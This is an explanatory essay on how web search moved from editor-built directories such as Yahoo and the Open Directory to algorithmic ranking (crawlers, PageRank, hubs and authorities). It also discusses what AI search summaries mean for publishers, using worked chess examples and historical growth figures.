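# Why Search Moved from Human-Built Directories to Algorithmic Ranking, and What This Suggests about AI and Content Curation

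## From website lists to search engines to AI answers

The World Wide Web has no built-in index. A browser can fetch any public page whose address the reader already has, and it can follow a link from one page to the next, but neither is much use to a reader who knows only the subject. Since 1993 people have filled the gap in several ways. Editors compiled web directories by hand, and these were among the main guides to the web in the mid-1990s. Search engines, in which software collects and ranks the pages, had taken over most of the work by the early 2000s. Since 2024 Google, the largest search engine, has also shown answers that a language model writes, often above the links. (A language model is software that has learned from a great mass of text how to produce more of it.)

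Website lists, search engines and AI answer services are all intermediaries, meaning services that direct readers to publishers. A publisher here is anyone who produces web pages, from a national newspaper to a retired teacher with a site about chess. The National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005), a study by an American advisory body, describes finding things on the internet as a two-sided process in which readers want to reach the right page and publishers want readers to reach theirs.

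### One question, three systems

Someone learning chess might want to know whether a king in check can castle. Castling moves the king and a rook in a single turn, and the rules forbid it while the king is in check.

In 1997 the learner might have used a web directory, which is a list of websites that people have chosen, described and sorted into categories. In the Yahoo Directory, they could click through recreation, games and board games to reach chess. The chess category listed sites with a few words about each, but these entries described whole sites and didn't include details from their pages, so they didn't answer the learner's question. The learner would have to pick a likely site, such as a chess club's site for beginners, and look for the rules from its front page. Yahoo would get a few page views, and the club would get a visitor.

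By 2003 the learner was more likely to type "castle out of check" into Google. In algorithmic search, software collects pages in advance, indexes their words and orders the results by a formula. Google's formula used PageRank, a measure of a page's importance computed from links. The learner saw a list of titles, each with a short extract, or snippet, from the page. One click led straight to the paragraph on castling, deep inside a site, and the page's publisher received the visit. Even before AI summaries, the snippet sometimes contained the answer and the learner left without clicking on anything, which is called a zero-click search.

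A search engine of that period had little besides the query to indicate what the user meant. The National Research Council gives the example of "Paris", which could bring back the French capital, the Greek hero, a town in Texas and plaster of paris. Likewise, someone learning chess who typed only "castle" might have got pages about fortresses. Directory users avoided this problem by clicking down to the chess category, but they had to guess correctly where an editor would have put the subject.

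In 2026 the learner can type the whole question as a sentence. Above the usual links, Google may show a short paragraph explaining that a king may not castle while in check or across an attacked square. This is an AI summary, which a language model writes from retrieved web pages, and it normally includes links to some of them. A learner who wants a diagram or doubts the answer may follow a link to a publisher's site. Many will already have what they came for and will visit only Google, although other people wrote the pages used for the answer.

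Google's version on its ordinary results page is the AI Overview. AI Mode is its separate conversational search, which answers in written text throughout. But Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that the company had recently joined the two into one search experience. He also said that Google's AI features were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. That total doesn't give the rate of clicks per search, so it can't show whether publishers receive more or fewer visits than before.

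If the learner had wanted last night's tournament results instead of a rule, an aggregator might have served better. An aggregator gathers links or extracts from many sources in one place, such as a page of chess headlines from twenty newspapers. People, software or both may choose them. If the reader needs only the headline and the first two lines, they don't click through to the newspaper, so it gets no visit.

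### The main dates

Tools for finding things on the internet are older than the web. In 1989, programmers at McGill University in Montreal released Archie, an index of files that its contributors thought interesting. In 1992, two programmers at the University of Nevada created Veronica, which indexed Gopher, a text-based system of linked files that the web soon displaced. According to the National Research Council, Veronica was the first service to build its index with software robots. So people were already using both human selection and automatic collection before most of the public had heard of the web.

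Both had appeared on the web itself by 1993. The council gives that year for the first directory, the WWW Virtual Library of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The date is slightly uncertain, because the Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of Internet search* traces the library back to a list Berners-Lee kept at CERN and seems to place that list earlier.

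Matthew Gray, then a student at MIT, wrote the first crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and records what it finds. Gray's *Credits and Background* dates the crawler, called the World Wide Web Wanderer, to the spring of 1993. It collected the addresses of sites but did not let anyone search their text. Several search engines with their own crawlers opened later that year, but none indexed every word on a page. WebCrawler, built by a student at the University of Washington, did so in 1994.

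| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | First web directory (the WWW Virtual Library) and first crawlers |
| January 1994 | Jerry Yang and David Filo, two Stanford graduate students, start the directory that becomes Yahoo |
| June 1998 | The Open Directory Project, later known as DMOZ, opens with volunteer editors |
| 1998 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also at Stanford, announce Google; the full service follows in 1999 |
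| October 2002 | Yahoo makes crawler-based listings its main search results |
| December 2014 | Yahoo closes its directory |
| March 2017 | AOL, by then the owner of DMOZ, closes it |
| May 2024 | Google launches AI Overviews |

The Eclectic Light Company gives the same opening and closing years for both directories. Growth Memo's *The Data Behind Google's AI Overviews*, an analysis of search traffic, dates the launch of AI Overviews to May 2024.

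Search engines replaced directories gradually, and the two overlapped. Yahoo kept its directory open for twelve years after demoting it. It had used Google as its default supplier of search results since 2000, while Google added listings from the Open Directory to its own service. The National Research Council found that directories and search engines had merged as businesses by 2004, with Google offering a directory and Yahoo running a search engine.

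AI answers are the newest stage of search. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they do often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Across nine countries, 57% of people had seen or used AI answers in search within the past week, and in the six countries with earlier data, 51% now use a standalone system such as ChatGPT every week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

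### How fast the web grew

The first directory had very few sites to cover. The National Research Council puts the number at 200 in 1993, the year a University of Illinois laboratory released Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to people outside research. From June 1993 to December 1995, the number doubled every three months. From December 1997 to December 2000, it doubled about every ten months, which still multiplied the total by about twelve in three years.

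The figure of 200 dates from a period of rapid growth. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) lists 130 sites in June 1993 and 623 in December, so 200 fits the late summer and would have been far too low by December. The later counts are 2,738 for June 1994, 10,022 for December 1994 and 23,500 for June 1995. The number of sites therefore doubled seven and a half times in two years, or once every 3.2 months, which is close to the council's rate.

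The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the council took its earliest counts from Gray, as did *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3*, another common source. Nearly all the commonly repeated figures for the size of the web in 1993 and 1994 come from one student's program, which could find a site only by following a link to it, and which Gray improved along the way. The much-quoted figure of exactly 100,000 sites for January 1996, also from Gray's table, is even less reliable. The Wanderer made its regular runs only until June 1995, and a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, concludes that the round figure must be an estimate.

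Data from Merit, the organisation that kept the records of the main American internet backbone, also show a steep climb, independently of the Wanderer. The web's share of traffic on the backbone rose from 0.5% in June 1993 to 23.9% in March 1995, according to figures that Gray reproduces.

For the years between the council's two periods, *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3* reports 525,906 sites in November 1996 and 1,553,998 a year later, a doubling roughly every eight months. Percentage growth was slowing, but the number of sites added each month was rising, which meant more work for anyone trying to look at each new site. Gray's figures imply about 80 additional sites a month in the second half of 1993 and about 2,200 a month in the first half of 1995. Between October and November 1997, the timeline's total rose by 87,000, or about 2,800 a day.

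Counting sites also understates the web's size, since one site may hold thousands of pages. Lycos, an early search engine, had indexed 1.5 million documents by January 1995 and more than 60 million by November 1996. Google's index had passed 1.3 billion pages by the end of 2000. These figures cover only what the engines had collected, and the web itself was larger.

In 1993 it was still practical to announce new websites one at a time. From June of that year, the laboratory that made Mosaic published a list of them called "What's New" almost daily, with no subject index. Other readers guessed addresses by typing a brand name followed by ".com". When the list ended in June 1996, there were 230,000 sites by Gray's estimate.

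### Curators and publishers

The chess learner's answer depended on two separate jobs, publishing and curation. Somebody published a page that explains castling, and somebody else, or a piece of software, picked that page out of all the others and showed it to the learner. Curation means choosing, ordering and describing material that other people made.

Curators are much older than the web. The National Research Council lists librarians, travel agents and estate agents among the people who traditionally linked searchers with what they wanted, and credits them with "selecting, collecting, organizing, conserving, and prioritizing information resources". They also asked their clients what the information was for, and advised them on what to trust. In travel, choosing a flight and operating it are separate jobs, done by the agent and the airline. When booking sites took over much of the choosing,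 many agents had to find other services to charge for, but airlines still sold seats to passengers.

The same person or company can both publish and curate. A newspaper publishes its own reporting and curates when it links to somebody else's. A directory editor who wrote one line about a chess site was also a publisher, on a very small scale. The Mining Company, a directory that opened in 1997 and later became About.com, had its guides write whole articles to go with their links. In such cases, it matters which of the two jobs a new technology takes over and who earned a living from that job.

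When Yahoo moved its main results from its directory to a crawler, software took over from editors the job of choosing pages. A chess club's page on castling stayed the same, and readers still had to visit it to learn the rule. AI software also selects pages, but it then produces a summary that people can read instead of visiting them. Search engines displaced directory editors, while AI summaries could take visits away from people who publish the information, including whoever wrote the explanation of castling.

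## How human-built directories worked and why they fell behind

Directory editors handled websites one at a time, spending some minutes looking at each site and writing about it. The Open Directory, the volunteer-run list that the browser company Netscape bought in October 1998, published its rules for editors, so its routine is easy to follow. Suppose that in late 2000 the chess club with the page on castling wanted a listing there.

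### From submission to listing

The club's webmaster first had to choose a category. According to Search Engine Watch's *How The Open Directory Works*, a guide for site owners from about 2001, the easiest way was to search the directory for the words the owner hoped to be found under and look through the categories that came up. This was awkward for a chess club, because sites with a strong local character belonged in a Regional branch sorted by place, while a guide to the rules belonged under chess. Owners were supposed to submit the home page to the single best category and leave any second listing to the editors. The form asked for a title, an address and a description of no more than 25 to 30 words.

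The submission then joined the category's queue of "unreviewed sites", which an editor saw after logging in. The editor opened the site and decided whether to list it. Under the Open Directory Project's *ODP Guidelines* in December 2000, the main questions were whether the site had useful content that the category lacked, was kept current, and would appeal to a broad range of users. Editors could also find sites themselves. When they typed in an address, the software drafted a title and description from the page and warned them if the directory already had the site.

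Editors then rewrote the submissions. They cut promotional language, exclamation marks and openings such as "Welcome to". They also removed tricks such as starting a title with "aaa" to reach the top of listings that ran in alphabetical order. This left one or two lines of fact. The guidelines' model entry for a band called Abdominal Snowmen mentions audio clips, illustrations and a list of the band's songs with the word "monkey" in them. In a webmasters' forum thread about the word limit, hutcheson, writing as an editor, told owners to assume that "not a word of it will survive the editing process" (jimnoble, hutcheson and g1smd, 2005).

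The finished entry usually went into one category and linked to the site's front page. Editors needed a good reason to link to inner pages. So the club would probably have had one entry, under chess or its home town, and its page on castling would have had none. A crawler then checked the directory's links from time to time and flagged for editors any sites that seemed to be down.

### What the reader had to guess

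To show how readers moved through a directory, the National Research Council uses the example of someone who wanted administration tools for the DNS, the system that turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. In March 2005 the path through the Yahoo Directory was:

Computers and Internet → Communications and Networking → Protocols → DNS → Administration Tools

Yahoo's directory had 14 top-level topics. One of them, Computers and Internet, had 48 categories, plus two sponsored by advertisers, and one of the 48, Communications and Networking, had 40 subtopics. To find DNS tools there, a reader had to know that the DNS counts as a protocol and guess that Yahoo's editors had filed the tools under the thing they administer. But a DNS tool is also software, so the reader could reasonably have started in Software, another of the 48 categories, which had 50 subtopics. It was easy to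 go back and try another branch, as the council notes, but a reader who found nothing couldn't tell whether they had taken a wrong turn or the directory had no such site.

Readers could also use the directory's own search box, which searched the editors' summaries, not the text of the sites. Suppose the editor had described the chess club's site like this: "Beginners' guide to the rules, opening lessons, problem of the week, club calendar and results from local league matches since 1998." This 21-word description is fair, but a search for "castle out of check" would find neither "castle" nor "check" in it. If the site had 40 pages of 300 words each, the description would be less than 0.2% as long as the site's text. Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Directory* compares this to looking for a book with a card catalogue that gives 25 words on each title, whereas a search engine could look through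 every page of every book.

Rewriting could make the problem worse. According to Search Engine Land, some sites that got into Yahoo were "effectively invisible" to searchers because an editor had taken out the important words. Another forum contributor, skibum (2000), suspected that the Open Directory had a rule against repeating the category's name in descriptions. A shop listed under "cellular phones" might then have a description without those words. Such a rule would make sense for people browsing, who could already see the heading, but much less sense for people searching.

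Browsing did have advantages, such as helping people find companies without guessing which words those companies used about themselves. PC World's *Directories*, a comparison from about 2000, describes a business in Los Angeles that needs a sign and knows of only one sign maker. The owner could search Yahoo for that company, find its category, and click once more to see a list of its competitors.

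### The argument over fixed categories

Shirky (2005), in *Ontology is Overrated*, blamed the category tree itself. He used "ontology" to mean a set of categories chosen in advance to cover whatever might come up. He began with libraries, where a printed book can sit in only one place, so a librarian has to decide what it is mainly about, even when it covers two subjects equally. The Library of Congress puts the Balkan Peninsula on the same level as Asia, which looks absurd as geography. Shirky argued that the scheme divides up shelves of books, so its categories follow the number of books on each subject.

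Yahoo gave each subject one main location in its directory, even though a web link, unlike a book on a shelf, can appear in any number of places. Under Entertainment, the entry for Books and Literature carried an "@" sign, which meant that the actual category was in Humanities. Readers who went there to find booksellers found that those were listed under Business. According to Shirky, Yahoo also allowed an address to appear in no more than three places, partly to keep out spam.

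He also argued that anyone who makes categories in advance has to guess how strangers think and predict how the world will change. A cataloguer who filed a book about Dresden under East Germany was assuming that East Germany would last. A search engine can group pages after a reader enters a query, so it can list pages containing both "obstreperous" and "Minnesota", a category no editor would create. Shirky accepted that fixed categories work well for small, stable collections with clear edges, expert cataloguers and trained users, and gave the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual as an example, but the web was nearly the opposite in each of these respects.

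Librarians and others who worked with catalogues objected that Shirky had confused the shelf with the catalogue. Merholz (2005), in *Clay Shirky's Viewpoints are Overrated*, pointed out that a library book has one shelf number but several subject headings, so readers can find the same history of San Francisco under any of them. He also defended the thesaurus, which connects different words for the same thing, so that a scientist who looks up "bird flu" can also find articles labelled "avian flu". When Merholz searched Google for "home security", he got many irrelevant results, whereas Yahoo's directory led him to relevant sites.

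In *Beneath the Metadata*, Peterson (2006), a librarian at Montana State University, criticized Shirky's preferred alternative of letting readers attach their own labels, or tags, to links. If one person tags an article "white horse" and another tags it "black horse", both tags stay in the system and the index contradicts itself, whereas a trained cataloguer would have to choose one.

These replies are right about libraries. Yahoo chose its three-place limit, and classification didn't require it. But every extra heading takes more of a skilled person's time, and the librarians conceded this. *Why we need librarians* (Weinberger, 2007) quotes Thomas Mann of the Library of Congress, who argued that a scholar studying tribute payments in the Peloponnesian War needs professional cataloguing. Mann also wrote that nobody in their right mind would propose such cataloguing for billions of websites,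 and that librarians should concentrate on books, which appear in manageable numbers. The remaining objection to directories is therefore about labour more than the logic of categories.

By 2005, search engines had overtaken directories, so Shirky was explaining an outcome he already knew. He offers little evidence that readers preferred search. He says Google made its copy of the Open Directory less prominent because almost no one used it, but he gives no figures.

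### Yahoo's staff and the Open Directory's volunteers

Yahoo paid its editors, whom it called surfers, but it had too few of them, and new sites faced long delays from about 1996 to 1999. According to Search Engine Land, there was talk of regulating Yahoo as a gateway to the web. Jerry Yang, one of Yahoo's founders, gave a small mailing list of marketers a code, "(yahoo)", that got their submissions processed faster. The marketers kept the code secret and were proud to have it. Older listings also suffered from link rot, as the pages they linked to moved or disappeared.

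Rich Skrenta and Bob Truel, two engineers at Sun Microsystems, thought Yahoo had assigned too few people to its directory. *Humans Do It Better* (Sherman, 2000) describes how they borrowed a solution from open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone may use. In June 1998 they opened a directory that any suitable volunteer could help edit. New editors received one small category and had to prove themselves before they got more. Senior editors could work anywhere in the directory. Editors checked each other's entries and argued in private forums, where they wrote more than 100,000 posts in about a year.

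The founders also let other companies use the listings for free, provided that every page showing them carried a credit with a link to the form for becoming an editor. In April 1999 the search engine Lycos began featuring the listings above results from its own crawler, and the number of volunteers rose so fast that the project had to screen them more strictly. The Open Directory recruited editors through other companies' websites at almost no cost, while Yahoo had to pay for each editor it added.

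PC World preferred the volunteer-edited Open Directory to Yahoo. It found the Open Directory's lists well organised and its descriptions clear, while some of Yahoo's entries had cryptic descriptions or none. Volunteers could also bring knowledge that a general editor lacked. Steven Kassel, who edited tax and finance categories, left out or moved sites offering to represent people with tax problems if the owner didn't appear to have a professional licence. But people who know a trade well often work in it, so an editor might be deciding on a competitor's listing.

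### Could directories scale?

The usual explanation for the decline of directories is that they "could not scale", and we can test this with the Open Directory's figures. The first three columns of numbers come from Sherman, who gives most of them as minimums, and the last two are calculated from those by division.

| Date | Editors | Sites | Categories | Sites per editor | Sites per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
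| June 1998 | 200 | 27,000 | 2,000 | 135 | 14 |
| October 1998 | 4,500 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 22 | 40 |
| April 1999 | 8,000 | 430,000 | 65,000 | 54 | 7 |
| Mid-2000 | 22,000 | 1,500,000 | 240,000 | 68 | 6 |

The June figures cover the first two weeks of a very small project. From October 1998, when Netscape took over, to mid-2000, the number of listed sites grew fifteenfold. The number of websites was then doubling about every ten months, so it grew a little more than fourfold in the same 21 months. The number of editors grew almost fivefold, so recruitment alone roughly matched the growth of the web, and the average number of listings per editor tripled. "Could not scale" is therefore wrong if it means that the number of listed sites grew more slowly than the number of websites in these years.

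The directory started from a low base. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* reports 1.55 million sites for November 1997. If that number doubled every ten months, there were about 3.3 million sites in October 1998 and 14 million in July 2000. On that rough estimate, the share listed in the Open Directory rose from 3% to just over 10%. Editors never aimed to list every site, and they rejected many. Some of the listings counted as sites were pages within a site, so the true share was somewhat lower.

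The early pace also didn't last. Listings doubled in less than three months at first, but by 1999 and 2000 doubling took about eight months, and the directory was growing only a little faster than the web. It passed two million listings in August 2000 and took until December 2003 to reach four million. By then many readers had moved to search engines, which may have discouraged volunteers, so the slowdown doesn't show that recruitment had reached a natural limit.

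Google's index held 1.3 billion individual pages at the end of 2000, which would have come to about 59,000 for each of the 22,000 volunteer editors. At one minute per page, each editor would have needed nearly 1,000 hours to review them once, and many of the pages would have changed by then. The Open Directory avoided this by listing sites and leaving readers to find the right page.

The category tree also grew much faster than the number of sites in it. Between October 1998 and mid-2000, the number of categories rose almost a hundredfold, and the average number of sites in each fell from 40 to six. The average is a crude measure, because categories near the top mostly hold other categories. Still, according to the Open Directory Project's own rules, splitting a category with fewer than 20 links generally makes things harder to find.

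Each new entry also added to the upkeep, because an editor might later have to correct it. Software helped with dead links, and Chris Tolles, the project's marketing director, told Sherman that they stayed below half of one per cent, which would be fewer than 7,500 of the 1.5 million. If Tolles was right, the Open Directory had largely solved the problem that drove its founders away from Yahoo. But checking for dead links doesn't show whether a site still matches its description. Editors had to judge that, and their number shrank to about 7,330 active in August 2006. Even if the list had stayed at the four million entries of 2003, each editor would have had about 550 to look after.

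### Queues, rejections and disputes

For site owners, the shortage of labour mainly meant delays. Around 2001, the normal wait at the Open Directory was up to three weeks. If the wait was longer, Search Engine Watch suggested resubmitting the site and sending the editor a polite note. Some categories had no editor, so owners had to contact the editor of a broader category. Waits later ranged from a few days to months or even years. A server failure in October 2006 also kept editors from working for about two months.

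Site owners often couldn't tell whether their submissions were delayed or rejected, because the project did not notify them of rejections. *About DMOZ*, a page for webmasters, supposes that many were waiting for a decision that an editor had already made. Owners could ask on a public forum, where some editors would look up a submission and usually explain a rejection.

In defence of the queue, hutcheson (2007) argued that it was only one of several ways editors found sites, and not a very good one, because the large majority of suggestions could never be useful. This is a fair answer to site owners who thought they had a right to prompt service, but readers might still miss a good new site for months because no editor had looked at it.

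Other search services used copies of the directory, which added further delays. These copies were usually a week to a month behind the original, and in August 2007 Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had updated its copy for the first time in 19 months.

By mid-2000 the project also accepted fewer than 20% of the people who applied to be editors. Tolles said that staff considered an applicant's qualifications, the quality of the application, the category's place in the tree and how many editors it already had. The Open Directory's volunteer-run successor, Curlie, has a guide called *New Editor Applications* that gives one reason for caution: some applicants appear interested only in promotion. Accepting more applicants would have shortened the queues, but it would also have let in more people with something to sell.

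Some owners believed such people had become editors anyway. At a search-engine conference in San Francisco in November 1999, a participant said a competitor had become an editor and maliciously deleted all her company's listings. Others made similar charges in online discussion groups. Robert Hoffman, an editor, replied that he had never seen such behaviour in his area and that the project kept logs and reviewed complaints. Rick Bier, a former editor, said senior editors would remove anyone they caught favouring their own site. Sherman found the charges hard to substantiate and thought many of the critics sounded like rejected webmasters or former editors.

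Suspicion continued after Sherman wrote. Search Engine Roundtable ran headlines about an editor's account for sale on eBay in October 2005 and about alleged extortion by an editor in August 2007. These headlines don't show how common abuse was, but the motive is clear enough. A listing in the Open Directory also appeared on the many search services that copied it, so one unpaid editor could affect a company's visibility on all of them.

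### Sherman's forecast

As late as July 2000, Sherman, a search consultant who also wrote about web search for About.com, thought the Open Directory was leading a revival of human-made directories that was "toppling" crawler-based search engines as the main gateways to the web. He called it "probably a safe bet" that the project would thrive.

Much of what Sherman reported was accurate. The Open Directory was growing fast, by its own count it had more links than Yahoo, and its potential audience had come close to Yahoo's. He also saw the two main dangers, the explosive growth of the web and the project's dependence on its new parent company, AOL. He relied on Tolles about the web's growth, and Tolles expected better editing tools to help the project keep up. The tools could make an editor quicker, but someone still had to visit each site. His evidence about AOL was its record of support so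 far, and AOL did keep the directory open until 2017, long after most readers had left.

His argument from popularity failed first. The directory's large audience consisted of users of AOL, Lycos, AltaVista and the other services that displayed its listings, and these services could drop the listings whenever they had something better. The free licence had attracted them quickly but gave them no reason to stay.

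Sherman also saw search companies' interest in the Open Directory as a sign of its quality. One of his two examples was Google, which reordered the listings using its own ranking. Google's president, Sergey Brin, praised the directory's information but added that "it's tedious to browse". Sherman's forecast depended on readers continuing to browse, and he didn't consider what would happen if software could take them straight to a page.

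## How search engines ranked pages by their links

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. One program collects pages, another indexes their words, and a third looks up each query in the index and ranks the matching pages. By 1997 the large engines could collect and index tens of millions of pages, but they ranked them badly. Engines fixed this by using the links that people had already made between pages.

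### Collecting and indexing pages

A crawler fetches a page, notes the links on it and adds their addresses to its list of pages to fetch next. According to the National Research Council, a crawler that starts from sites with many links will soon reach the most visited parts of the web. The crawler's operator has to decide how deep to go into each site and how often to return. Crawling has to continue because pages keep changing, and a search engine that returns too rarely will send people to pages that have moved.

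To be listed in the Open Directory, the chess club's webmaster had to choose a category, write a description and wait for an editor. With a crawler, the webmaster didn't have to submit anything, and nobody at the search company had to review the site. If another site linked to the club's front page, and the front page linked to a page on castling, the crawler could find the castling page by following those links.

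*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes how the first version of Google worked. Its crawlers had fetched 24 million pages, totalling 147 gigabytes. An indexing program recorded the words on each page, along with their position, capitalisation and approximate type size. A sorting program then converted the list of words for each page into a list of pages for each word, like the index at the back of a book.

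Suppose "castle" appears on pages 1, 2, 5 and 9 of a very small web, and "check" on pages 2, 6 and 9. When someone types both words, the engine compares the two lists and finds pages 2 and 9 without reading any page again. Since it also stores where on the page each word appears, it can rank a page higher if the two words are in the same sentence.

### Why keyword matching returned junk

The index shows which pages contain the words but not which pages are good. In November 1997, the top engines claimed to cover between 2 million and 100 million documents, so a common query could match tens of thousands of pages. Brin and Page noted that the number of indexed documents had grown enormously, but people would still look only at the first few tens of results.

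Engines had borrowed their ranking methods from information retrieval, a field that mostly worked with small, orderly collections such as scientific papers or news stories. One standard method ranks documents by how closely their words resemble the query. A crude version would score each page by the share of its words that match. If the club's 300-word page on castling uses "castle" eight times and "check" six times, it scores just under 5%. A page that consists of the words "Castle? Check our prices!" scores 50% and comes first.

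Real engines were more sophisticated, but they made the same kind of mistake. Brin and Page saw a major engine respond to the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Some people argued that users should type longer, more exact queries. Brin and Page disagreed "vehemently", because the web had plenty of good material about Clinton and an engine should be able to find it.

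Site owners also wrote their pages to suit the engines. They could put popular words in metatags, which are labels in a page's code that browsers don't normally display. Librarians and others had hoped these labels would work as a catalogue for the web, but the National Research Council says they expected honest descriptions and got a great deal of deliberate misrepresentation. Directory editors removed misleading descriptions by hand, while crawlers collected whatever they found. By 1998, according to Brin and Page, numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit.

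Honest pages caused trouble too, because they often left out the words that other people would use to describe them. IBM's home page did not contain the word "mainframes" in the late 1990s, and the home pages of the big search engines did not contain the phrase "search engines". Engines could fail even at easy searches, such as one for an exact name. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its own name, though four queries are too few to give a failure rate.

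### What the engines missed

An engine also can't return a page that its crawler has never fetched. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles, of the NEC Research Institute, estimated in *Nature* in July 1999 that the web had contained about 800 million indexable pages that February. Northern Light, the engine with the largest index, covered roughly 16% of them. *Searching for the perfect engine* (Schofield, 1999) lists their figures for rivals including AltaVista (15.5%), HotBot (11.3%) and Lycos (2.5%). Eleven large engines together covered about 42%, so a reader could find many more pages by using several engines than by using one.

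The true coverage was probably lower. *Counting Angels on a Pinhead* (Dahn, 2000) points out that the estimate of 800 million pages left out those behind passwords and search forms, and that most engines ignored PDF files. About 9.8% of Northern Light's index also consisted of dead links, and removing them lowers its coverage from 16% to 14.4%. The total was a rough estimate from a small sample, and a few sites with millions of pages each could have skewed it.

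So search engines, like directories, left out most of the web, but they still covered far more of it than directories did. Northern Light had indexed 128 million pages in February 1999, and two months later the Open Directory listed 430,000 sites, or about 300 indexed pages for every listed site. The web was also growing quickly. Lawrence and Giles had estimated the indexable web at 320 million pages in December 1997, and by February 1999 it was two and a half times that size. But a common query already matched more pages than a reader could look at, and a larger index only added more matches, so the engines needed a better way to choose the first ten results.

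### PageRank

Brin and Page looked for evidence of quality outside the page itself. Scholars had long judged journals and papers by counting how often others cited them, and a link is a little like a citation. PageRank starts from a count of links and changes it in two ways. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page also links to many others. The formula is:

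PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

PR(A) is the score of page A, and T1 to Tn are the n pages that link to it. PR(T1) is the score of page T1, and C(T1) is the number of links from T1 to other pages. The damping factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85.

With that setting, every page starts with a score of 1 − 0.85, or 0.15, even if no page links to it. It then gains 85% of the score of each page that links to it, divided by the number of links on that page.

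Suppose that D, a page of recommended chess links, has only one link, which goes to the club's castling page, X. Ten pages link only to D. Four other pages link only to a rival castling page, Y. Nobody links to any of those fourteen pages.

| Page | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any page without incoming links | 0.15 + 0 | 0.15 |
| D, with links from ten such pages | 0.15 + 0.85 × (10 × 0.15) | 1.425 |
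| X, with one link from D | 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.425 | 1.36 |
| Y, with links from four pages | 0.15 + 0.85 × (4 × 0.15) | 0.66 |
| X, if D links to 20 pages | 0.15 + 0.85 × (1.425 ÷ 20) | 0.21 |

X scores twice as high as Y, even though X has one link and Y has four, because X's link comes from D, which ten people thought worth linking to. Y would need links from ten obscure pages to overtake X. But X's score also depends on how few pages D links to. If D links to two pages, X's score falls to 0.76, which is still higher than Y's. If D links to three, X's score falls to 0.55, which is lower than Y's. If D links to 20, X scores only slightly higher than a page with no links to it.

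The example is easy to calculate because its links all run in one direction, but links on the real web form loops. If X links back to D, each page's score depends on the other's. The computer therefore starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. If D starts at 1.43 and X at 1.36, the next round gives 2.58 and 2.34, and the scores eventually settle at 5.59 and 4.91. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

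They also explained PageRank as the behaviour of a "random surfer", who keeps clicking on links, never goes back, and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is then the chance of finding the surfer there. They made two slips here. They described d as the chance that the surfer gets bored, but in the formula d is the chance that the surfer follows a link, and the chance of boredom is the remaining 15%. They also wrote that the scores of all pages add up to one, as probabilities should, but with this formula the scores add up to the number of pages, as long as every page has at least one outgoing link. In the example with the link back from X, the ten obscure pages have 1.5 between them, D has 5.59 and X has 4.91, which makes 12 for twelve pages. Dividing the (1 − d) term by the number of pages makes the total one without changing the order of the scores.

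A page's PageRank is the same for every query, so Google first had to use its index to find pages with the right words. It then ordered those pages using PageRank, how close together the words were, and whether they appeared in large or bold type. Brin and Page thought that for most popular subjects, even a search of page titles alone performed "admirably" when PageRank sorted the results. They were assessing their own system, though anyone could try the demonstration.

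### Link text, hubs and authorities

Most search engines treated a link's clickable words, called anchor text, as part of the page on which they appeared. Google also indexed them under the page the link led to. If someone on a chess forum linked the words "when you can't castle" to a club's page, Google could find that page by those words even if the club had used different ones. The World Wide Web Worm, a search engine from 1994, had already done this, mainly to reach images and other files without text. Brin and Page did it because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. They indexed 259 million pieces of anchor text for their 24 million pages, or nearly 11 per page.

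Chakrabarti, Dom and colleagues at IBM checked how closely link text fits the page it leads to. In *Automatic resource compilation by analyzing hyperlink structure and associated text*, they looked at links to Yahoo's home page in a set of more than 5,000 web pages and measured how far each link was from the nearest use of the word "Yahoo". The word was in the link itself in 880 of the 1,142 cases they report, or 77%. A page that many people link to by name is therefore easy to find by name, and the search engines of 1997 could have used link text to return their own home pages when people searched for their names.

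PageRank works less well for competitors, because they tend not to link to each other. Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, uses search engines as an example in *Hubs, Authorities, and Communities* (1999). Their home pages were all important and on the same subject, but each company wanted to keep its visitors. Many guides and lists connected them by linking to several engines at once. Kleinberg called such lists hubs and the pages they recommended authorities. A good hub links to many good authorities, and a good authority has links from many good hubs.

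This definition is circular too, and a computer solves it in much the same way. Suppose one list links to AltaVista, Excite and Infoseek, a second to AltaVista and Excite, and a third only to AltaVista. Each list starts with a hub score of 1. An engine's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the lists that link to it, so the three engines get 3, 2 and 1. Each list's new hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the engines it links to, which gives 6, 5 and 3. Recalculating the authority scores from these gives 14, 11 and 6. The computer repeats this, scaling the numbers down each time, until the order stops changing.

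Google calculated PageRank for its whole collection in advance, whereas Kleinberg's method analyzes a few thousand pages gathered for one query. Kleinberg's method takes more computation per query, but it can separate different meanings of a word. In his test with "jaguar", pages about the animal, the car and the American football team fell into three groups, because people who list wildlife sites don't usually link to car dealers.

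### How much ranking owed to human editors

Kleinberg's hubs are small web directories, each listing the sites that somebody had chosen on a subject. PageRank also used such choices, since it counted every link that an editor, a librarian or a hobbyist had made. Brin and Page criticised human-made lists as "subjective, expensive to build and maintain, slow to improve", and said that such lists couldn't cover every obscure topic. But their example of a single link that marks a page as worth looking at was a link from Yahoo's home page. They reasoned that Yahoo probably wouldn't link to a poor or broken page. Kleinberg's equivalent example was a page with two links to it, one from Yahoo's home page and one from Netscape's.

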